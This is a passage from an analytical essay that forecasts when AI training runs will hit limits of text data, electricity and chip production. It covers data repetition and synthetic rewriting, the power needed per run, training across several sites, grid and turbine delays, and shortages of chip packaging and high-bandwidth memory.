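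Both forecasts treat only part of web text as usable. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of it without hurting the model, and can train on that part up to five times. Epoch AI assumed that filtering cuts the stock to a fifth and repetition multiplies it by five, so the two adjustments cancel out.

Newer data still put the limit of the indexed web in 2028. Training compute growing 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 would reach it that summer. *Slowdown After 2028* lists two disclosed datasets from 2025, one of 36 trillion tokens for the Chinese model Qwen 3 and one of 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. At 2.24x a year, the larger dataset would grow to 500 trillion tokens in a little over three years, also in 2028.

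Fewer figures are public for 2026 because the leading companies do not disclose their datasets. Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta had used (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Arcee is not one of the largest developers, so this figure is weak evidence of whether dataset growth at the frontier has slowed.

### Sparse models need more text

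Chinchilla was a dense model, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they have many separate parts and use only a few for each token. Sparse models perform better for the same compute but need more text to do so.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* combines two measurements to estimate how much more data sparse models need. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for its largest Llama 3 model, which was dense. A January 2025 study found that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. Multiplying the two gives 240 tokens per active parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla ratio. The same text then supports a training run only a twelfth as large, so training that grows 5x a year reaches the data limit about 1.5 years sooner. Epoch AI noted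 in 2024 that sparsity could lower the limit by a factor of ten or more, but left it out of its forecast because researchers poorly understood how sparse models scale.

Companies also have a commercial reason to exceed the rule's ratio of text to model size, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers. Villalobos and colleagues considered five times that ratio a reasonable guess and calculated that it would bring the shortage forward by a year.

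The table shows the largest training run that each stock of text supports, and when runs growing 5x a year from Grok 4 would reach that size.

| Text | Tokens | Limit at 20 tokens per parameter | Limit at 240 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout's dataset | 40 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, mid-2025 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, late 2023 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, end of 2026 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, mid-2025 |
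| Indexed web | 500 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, summer 2028 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, early 2027 |
| Whole web, including private pages | 3,100 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, end of 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, spring 2029 |

The future dates are probably too early, since no known run has kept up with 5x growth since Grok 4. The higher ratio also seems unlikely to match current practice. At 240 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 would have needed about 140 trillion tokens, more than three times the largest dataset any developer had disclosed. xAI may have repeated its text or used much of the compute for post-training, but it may also have trained at a much lower ratio. Nesov's figure is better read as the pessimistic end of the range.

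Training runs could also keep growing after the text ran out. A developer can enlarge the model without enlarging the dataset, which reduces the second term of the loss formula but not the third. Epoch AI calculated that developers could increase this imbalance between model and data to a factor of up to 3,000 before further growth became ten times less effective than balanced growth. Running out of new text would therefore first reduce the returns on compute.

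### Repeating the same text

The usual estimate of what repetition adds comes from experiments that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. In their formula, *U* tokens that a model reads once and then repeats *R* more times are worth

*D* = *U* × [1 + *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

tokens of new text. The first repetitions are worth almost as much as new text and later ones almost nothing, so the total can never exceed *U*(1 + *R*\*). Villalobos and colleagues read the results as a maximum gain of between 3x and 15x. They capped it at 5x because the higher figure would take far more passes than developers normally make. The two years that a fivefold gain buys are already part of the 2028 forecast.

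More recent experiments suggest that large models gain less from repeated text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that each further pass did more harm than the one before, and that the harm was greater for larger models. These models were overfitting, or learning the particular documents at the expense of general patterns. The 2023 formula cannot describe this, because under it an extra pass never makes a model worse.

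Lovelace and colleagues then tested their formula against the older ones. For 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text. Theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 17.7 compared with 20.4. A developer short of text should therefore put some of the extra compute into a larger model instead of more passes.

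Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the form of the 2023 formula but let its ceiling vary. They fitted it to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found

ln *R*\* = 10.93 − 0.42 ln(*D*/*N*) − 0.41 ln *N*,

where *D* counts only the original text. At 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can make the text worth up to five times its size for a model of 600 million parameters. For 3 billion parameters the formula gives three times, and for 100 billion only one and a half. At that size, repetition would buy six months at 5x growth, and forecasts that count on a fivefold gain would put the shortage 18 months too late.

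That last step extends the formula to a model about 170 times larger than any in the experiment, so the result is only a rough guide. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that larger models can reuse data more, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model, so it does not settle the matter either.

The ceiling also depends on how developers train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With normal settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the models worse. The Stanford team prevented this by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, to up to 30 times its usual strength. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to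 match what this approach could achieve as the number and size of the models grew without limit.

That would add two years at 5x growth, though it takes a great deal of extra compute. Like repeating data, it provides a one-time gain.

### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as many as in the indexed web. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. Epoch concluded that all this could plausibly triple the available data, which would support about nine times the compute and buy 16 months if compute grows 5x a year. But its central estimates would only double the data, which would buy 10 months.

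The figure of 22 tokens per image is a guess about how compactly future models will store pictures. Meta's Chameleon, a model for text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image, while the most compact method Epoch found uses 32 tokens and a smaller vocabulary. Epoch's range is 2 to 290 tokens, which buys from about a month to just over three years. Counting a picture as more tokens does not add information to it, so the high end probably overstates the gain.

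It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video. Training on speech and text together has improved results in experiments, but Epoch AI found too little research to say whether this holds more widely. Villalobos and colleagues counted more visual data, equivalent to 1,650 trillion tokens, and still concluded it would not prevent a shortage.

Private text is also plentiful. The same study estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens of text and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and invite lawsuits, and the text is probably lower in quality than web pages. It is also split among rival companies, so nobody could put all of it into one training run.

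Paying people to write more would add little time. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Adding those words to the indexed web would extend growth at 5x by less than two and a half months.

Each of these supplies multiplies the stock of data once. People keep producing new pictures and messages, but far too slowly to match a need for data that more than doubles every year.

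### Rewriting the web

Text written or rewritten by AI models already makes up a large part of some datasets. For Arcee's models, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. Rewriting adds no facts, but a model may learn a fact better after seeing it in several forms.

The largest experiments came from Meta. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone.

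If this meant five to ten times as much usable text, it would buy 2.0 to 2.9 years at 5x growth. But Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web pages, and leading developers already filter theirs. Some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad writing, which filtering also removes. Rewritten text on its own was no better than the original, and larger models seemed to benefit less from a high share of it.

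*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper, used a stronger baseline, a 300-million-parameter model already tuned to get as much as possible from 200 million tokens by repetition. The researchers then added up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. The loss on ordinary web text kept falling but leveled off near 32 versions, where the gain equaled having 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations that connected them raised this to 1.80 times. At 5x growth, the first method buys six months and the second buys nine.

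Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. Their method, SynPro, also trains the rewriting model. They reward it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model in training has not yet learned to predict. They tested SynPro on models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each with a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. SynPro's output was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as repetition alone, which buys 1.5 to 2.0 years. With slightly more original text, one model reached 8.6 times. Rewriting stopped helping after about three rounds.

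Kim and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, while Yu and Xiong used the average score on nine question-answering and reasoning tests. Some of SynPro's output is questions and answers, which probably helps on such tests. SynPro's 2-billion-parameter model had a higher average than one trained entirely on new text, but it scored 54 percent to the other model's 56 on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday passages.

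Neither result shows that rewriting helps the largest models. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, paraphrasing beat repetition for small models, but its benefit shrank quickly as model size increased. Their formula gives a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter a gain of only about 3 percent. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) is more encouraging. It mostly tested a 1.2-billion-parameter model and found that its main results also held for models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Mixtures with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text scored best, although original web text remained essential for common sense and variety.

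The same study found that using a model larger than 1 billion parameters to rewrite text added little benefit. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the model that writes it, so a 1-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 0.3 percent to the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on its output. Compute is unlikely to limit the method, but the gain leveled off in every experiment that kept adding rewritten versions. Rewriting is another one-time multiplier, which would add perhaps six months to two years if it works at the largest scale.

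### Data that grows with compute

A supply of data will run out unless it grows along with compute. AI models can easily write enough text to keep up. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it, so a developer that used a quarter of its compute for writing could produce one new token for every token it trained on, at any scale. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

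A model's own writing gives it little new information to learn from. When researchers trained models on the unfiltered output of earlier models, the text lost its rarer patterns over several generations and became more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which mixing in human text reduced this problem, known as model collapse.

Kang and colleagues looked for the same effect after a single generation and found no sign of it with rewritten pages. They also tested textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from only a few keywords or an outline. Training on those chapters alone gave a much higher loss, and mixtures that included them showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

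Even when a model only rewrites existing text, its output needs supervision. Yu and Xiong asked an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into questions and answers, and only 35 percent of the results were faithful to the source. After they trained it with a reward for faithfulness, 96 percent were.

A model can add new information to training data if an outside check separates its good answers from its bad ones. Software can run a program against tests or verify a step in a proof, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep those that pass. Epoch AI estimated how much compute a similar method would need to create general training text. It assumed that using ten times the usual compute on each answer would let a model write as well as one trained with ten times the compute. Producing a dataset for that larger model would then take about as much compute as training it.

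Total compute would therefore double, which uses up five months of growth at 5x a year. But the data supply would then grow with compute and never run out. Epoch called the idea very speculative in 2024, since no developer had publicly shown it working in the pre-training of a leading model. Extra compute usually stops improving answers after a 10- to 100-fold increase, and if the checks are imperfect, the data may stop improving however much compute a developer uses.

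Reinforcement learning in post-training already uses compute to produce training data. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. More compute allows more attempts, so the amount of data grows with compute.

In 2025 it was unclear how far this could go. *Slowdown After 2028* noted that there was no public evidence of reinforcement learning teaching skills far beyond competition mathematics and coding. It also cited a study that compared models before and after such training, giving them many tries at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with a few tries, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 tries. This suggested that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, in which case the original model's abilities would limit what training could achieve.

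Results in 2026 make a low ceiling unlikely. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list AI work that includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Better base models and longer reasoning also contributed, so these results do not show how much came from reinforcement learning. The researchers also expect that developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on what AI agents do in simulations and in the real world.

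Tasks would then be the scarce input. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. Mathematics and programming can supply many of them, because software can check the answers. In fields such as law or management, a reliable check may take an expert's time or months of waiting, and more compute doesn't reduce either.

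Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, since compute spent on a model's attempts at tasks requires no new web pages. A developer that moved half of its training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning would delay its text shortage by five months at 5x growth. Moving nine tenths would delay it by 17 months.

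## How much time new power buys

Reinforcement learning can let a developer train without finding more text, but the chips still need electricity. The largest training run's power needs have grown 2.2x a year, so doubling the supply covers ten and a half months of growth.

### From compute to gigawatts

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the run needed 27 megawatts. If compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama.

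Epoch expected three changes to hold down the power a training run needs. The work chips did per watt was growing 1.28x a year, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double the work per watt again. Runs would also last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so a run with 5,000 times the compute would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. In the earlier formula, this means the power needed rises as compute with an exponent of 0.63.

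Not all of these savings can continue. A developer can switch to 8-bit numbers only once, which buys ten and a half months at most, and EPRI doubted that the switch would double efficiency in practice. Llama's run took 72 days, so one three times as long would take about seven months, which is close to the longest that makes sense. If runs did not get longer, the same calculation would give 17 gigawatts.

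Better buildings offer another one-time saving. Chips use only about 40 percent of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Raising that share to half would let the same supply run 25 percent more chips, which would buy about three and a half months.

### Forecasts for 2030

The later forecast by Epoch and EPRI started from runs of about 100 megawatts in early 2025. It repeatedly drew growth rates for compute, efficiency and run length at random from plausible ranges and combined them. In the central result, power demand grew 2.6x a year, faster than the historical 2.2x because the forecast assumed that runs would lengthen more slowly. The largest run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extended a historical trend of 2.1x a year and arrived at about 10 gigawatts.

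The gap between 4 and 16 gigawatts in these forecasts is only 21 months of growth at 2.2x a year. The forecasts describe how much power developers would want if compute kept growing. EPRI did not model the limits on supply and considered the upper end of its range harder to achieve. It also noted that developers whose runs stop getting longer might accept slower growth in compute instead of finding more power. In that case, demand for power would stay near the bottom of the range.

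### One campus or a network

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Larger campuses would strain the local grid. The nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, together had connections for 5 gigawatts. The country's largest power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

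A company that spread one training run over several regions could get 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The ninefold increase from 5 gigawatts to 45 covers ln 9 / ln 2.2 = 2.8 years of growth at 2.2x a year, or 2.3 years at 2.6x a year. At 2.2x a year, power needs would grow from the 150 megawatts of the data center that trained Grok 3 in early 2025 to 5 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 45 in spring 2032.

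However, 45 gigawatts was the top of a wide range. Epoch's central estimate was 8 gigawatts, which would allow seven more months of growth than a 5-gigawatt campus. Epoch expected US data centers to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 of those serving ordinary internet and cloud computing and the other 30 serving AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 percent of its share for one run, the run would get 8 gigawatts.

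AI has since grown much faster than that calculation assumed. Epoch AI later used chip sales to estimate that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, counting two and a half times each chip's power rating to cover cooling and other equipment. If half of that was in the United States, the share EPRI assumed, the country already had half of the AI capacity that Epoch had expected for 2030. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If the shares in the earlier calculation still applied, the largest training run would then get 26 gigawatts.

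The assumption that one run gets 80 percent of a company's capacity now looks too high. In 2025 Epoch AI found that AI power was divided about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a company had a third of 100 gigawatts and used a third of its share for one run, that run would have 11 gigawatts, enough for one more year of growth than a 5-gigawatt campus allows.

For now, developers can get enough power from a single site, without a network of them. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which leads in computing power, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. A training run that had followed the trend since Grok 3 would need about 600 megawatts, so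 any of the three could power it.

The power capacity of the largest single site has also kept up with need. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI, so computing per watt has risen 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent yearly improvement in the leading chips.

### Training across sites

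Developers can divide a training run between sites because training already works in batches. Each site holds a copy of the model. At each step, it processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes and update their copies before the next step. If the exchange takes too long, expensive chips sit idle.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. The network would link 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

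With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run would need about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. Epoch allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, so the network would add at most 5 percent to the training time. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber, which leaves most of the quarter second for sending data. Each link has to carry one 16-bit number for every parameter, or 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which takes 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second.

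Such a link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would cost far less than the data centers. Epoch estimated that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the servers $150 billion. Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to be the limit. Epoch's 2024 study reached the same conclusion, projecting links of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

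Actual networks may cost more. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put Microsoft's contracts for linking its data centers at over $10 billion, about 25 times the cost of Epoch's network. Even that would be a small part of the cost of a 10-gigawatt run.

Developers have already done this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get one. A network of sites has more links that can fail and needs permits from more authorities, and a future training method might require more communication than the network can carry. Epoch expects companies to switch to networks at around 10 gigawatts, with sites of a few hundred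 megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### New sources of power

Splitting a training run between sites makes more of the existing power supply usable but generates no electricity. New plants serve many users, so this section compares the power they add with demand from all US AI data centers. That demand was about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if the country has half the world's total, and will probably be around 25 by late 2026. EPRI expected it to grow about 1.6x a year, while Ostrovsky puts recent growth at about 2x. The table shows how long each source would cover growing demand if it were available today and AI got all of it.

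| Source | Amount | Need grows 1.6x a year | Need grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity | 76 GW | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| New gas plants, first year of building | 25 GW | 18 months | 12 months |
| New gas plants, second year | another 25 GW | 10 months | 7 months |
| One year of new renewables | about 10 GW on average | 9 months | 6 months |
| Two restarted nuclear reactors | 1.4 GW | 6 weeks | 1 month |

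**Spare grid capacity** is the largest source and needs no new power plants. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so many plants stand idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the US grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centers if those centers cut their annual power use by the equivalent of about 22 hours. A lab whose compute grows 5x a year would make up that loss, 0.25 percent of a year's computing, in 14 hours. A run spread over 23 sites could lose about three weeks a year if each site paused at a different time and all the others had to wait.

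The 76 gigawatts are an estimate of what the grid could carry, and no developer has contracted for anything close to that. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. But once a developer and a utility agree, the power could arrive as soon as the site is connected.

**On-site gas turbines** are the fastest proven option. Elon Musk's xAI used them to open a 140-megawatt data center in Memphis in 122 days. In that time, a power need growing 2.2x a year rises by 30 percent, so a project of that size and speed keeps up only while the largest run needs less than about 465 megawatts. On trend, the largest run passed that level in mid-2026. Developers can install more turbines at once, but they then also need a large gas pipeline. When Epoch AI surveyed planned AI data centers in October 2025, it knew of none with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.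 Most developers treated on-site gas as a stopgap until they could connect to the grid.

Larger gas plants take up to two years to build. The table assumes that the United States adds 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year, its average from 2000 to 2010. After two years of growth at 1.6x a year, US AI data centers would need 64 gigawatts, and the first 25 gigawatts from new plants would cover about eight months of further growth instead of 18.

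**Solar power with batteries** can also arrive within two years. By 2024 Meta had bought the output of two solar farms with a combined peak of 650 megawatts. A solar farm's average output is far below its peak, and Ostrovsky notes that today's batteries run down after a few hours, while a training run needs steady power day and night. AI would also have to compete with every other buyer for new renewable power. Epoch AI estimates that one year's construction of US renewables equals about 2 percent of the country's average generation, or roughly 10 gigawatts.

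**Nuclear plants** provide steady power, but they can add little of it soon. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner later said it would restart in 2027. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa, which is due to restart in early 2029. Each could supply a large campus, but together they cover only weeks of national growth, and there are few other closed reactors to restart. New reactors take much longer, and in 2024 Epoch AI found no full-scale plant under construction in the United States.

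Irish (2026), chief executive of the reactor developer Terrestrial Energy, compares six power sources in *The grid will fall short of AI’s power needs* and finds none that is fast, steady and large enough by itself. Irish singles out flexible demand, upgrades to existing plants and new transmission lines as worth paying for however much AI grows.

**Data centers in orbit** would have nearly constant sunlight and need no grid connection, but by the end of 2025 the only projects with public launch dates were experiments. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 that November. Google announced plans the same month to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Powering one H100 covers a few seconds of growth in American need for power, so capacity in orbit would have to grow enormously to matter before 2030.

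### What holds supply back

The United States generates plenty of electricity, but *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) identifies the problem as getting it to data centers. Transmission lines take about ten years to build, and in 2024 new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Users requesting 200 megawatts or more waited over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. At 2.2x a year, the power needed for the largest training run grows 37-fold in 55 months.

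Grid connections show few signs of getting faster. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September that utilities, transmission lines and grid connections could still take years to meet demand. Utilities also have reason to hesitate before building for a multi-gigawatt campus, because they may have no other customer for the power if AI demand falls or a young AI company goes bankrupt. Smaller sites in several regions reduce that risk, which is another argument for networks.

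Developers that bypass the grid face equipment shortages. GE Vernova, one of the main makers of gas turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. Much of that was for ordinary utilities. A customer without a reservation may therefore get its turbines after the date when a training run on trend would need 5 gigawatts. In 2024, transformers, which change the voltage so that a site can use the power, took up to two years to arrive. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that shortages of equipment and skilled workers threatened even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

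Martucci also listed local opposition among the threats. Soon after, on November 3, 2026, residents in ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Good evidence supports some of the opponents' complaints. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in neighborhoods near xAI's turbines.

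A local ban removes one site but doesn't change the national power supply, so its main effect is delay. If a developer loses six months by having to move, the power needed for the largest training run grows by 48 percent in that time. Bans may also push projects toward remote places with weaker grids, or toward on-site turbines, which cause some of the pollution that residents object to.

### Can developers pay their way past the limit?

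In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training, ahead of chips. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the United States can no longer assume that more computing will arrive on time and without using too much power. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* warns that the power shortage could halt the AI boom by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that his company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy.

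Epoch has become less worried about power. A December 2025 newsletter listed in its *AI energy use* argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up because power costs little compared with chips. A company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other users for electricity or pay for new plants.

The 2024 study put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and its power needs at 1.7 kilowatts. It estimated that building enough gas generation for one chip would cost $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the plant captured its carbon emissions, and that running the plant would add about $2,000. Even at the high end, power would add only 20 percent to the price of the chip.

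Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40 percent by 2030, because chips' performance per dollar was improving faster than their energy efficiency. With the newer growth factors, 1.49x a year for performance per dollar and 1.4x for efficiency, it would be about 29 percent. If the price of power doubled from its 2024 level, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by about 17 percent. Training costs grow that much in less than two months at 3.5x a year. Expensive electricity is therefore very unlikely to stop a developer that can still raise money for chips.

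Delay is the more serious problem, because paying more does not always bring power sooner. A developer can pay to move to the front of the queue for turbines, or pay another user to give up its place, but it cannot get a transmission line that takes ten years to build in two. Money helps most with the fast options, which are on-site gas and flexible use of the grid, but neither has yet supplied a multi-gigawatt training site. Epoch AI accepted that growth might stall at a few gigawatts for this reason, but thought training runs should at least get that far.

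The estimated date of the limit also depends on the demand forecast. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that AI-focused data centers will triple their electricity use by 2030, growing only about 1.25x a year. At that rate, the 76 gigawatts of spare grid capacity would last more than six years instead of two or three. But the forecast is for total electricity use, which can grow slowly while the largest training run takes a bigger share of it.

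So far the builders have the better record, since the largest site has kept doubling every ten months despite long waits for grid connections. That record is a weaker guide to the years after 2028, because the first gigawatt sites had the best locations available. OpenAI's Stargate program will be an early test. It had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 by 2029, spread over seven US sites. If the sites open on time and OpenAI links them, they could supply enough power for training runs to stay on trend until spring 2030. If they open a year late, the power a run needs will have more than doubled in the meantime.

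## How much time new chip production buys

A site with enough power still needs chips. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Labs cannot keep training runs growing 5x a year forever by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

AI chip designers can also take a larger share of factory output, since most advanced factories still make chips for phones, computers and networks. How much time new production buys depends on how much of that output is left to take and how fast the factories can grow.

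### How factories make an AI chip

Production starts with logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces about 90 percent of the world's advanced logic. It prints many copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Its most advanced processes have names such as 5nm and 3nm, and a lower number means smaller, more efficient transistors.

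High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stores data and feeds it quickly to the logic circuits. It consists of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

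Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so an existing factory can turn a new order into chips in about four months. A new logic or memory factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use it.

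### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Demand for AI chips jumped in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year and 422,000 in the last. Packaging could not keep up, because a new packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output.

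TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and suppliers. Epoch AI collected the figures through 2025. The later ones come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on supply-chain sources.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6x |
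| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | 1.9x |
| 2027 (target) | about 200,000 or more | 1.5x or more |

TSMC originally aimed for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Suppliers regard the 2027 target as a minimum, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how memory became the tighter limit in 2025. The four designers' share of HBM jumped early that year, and by the second half they were using nearly all of it. US export controls had freed some supply by cutting off Chinese buyers, to whom Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. But new chips needed much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. Memory accounted for $20 billion of the about $30 billion rise in the four designers' component spending from 2024 to 2025.

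In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines.

Packaging also remained scarce. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In October the company told investors that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Memory was probably still the scarcest component in late 2026, but neither of the other two had much spare capacity.

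### What a doubling of packaging buys

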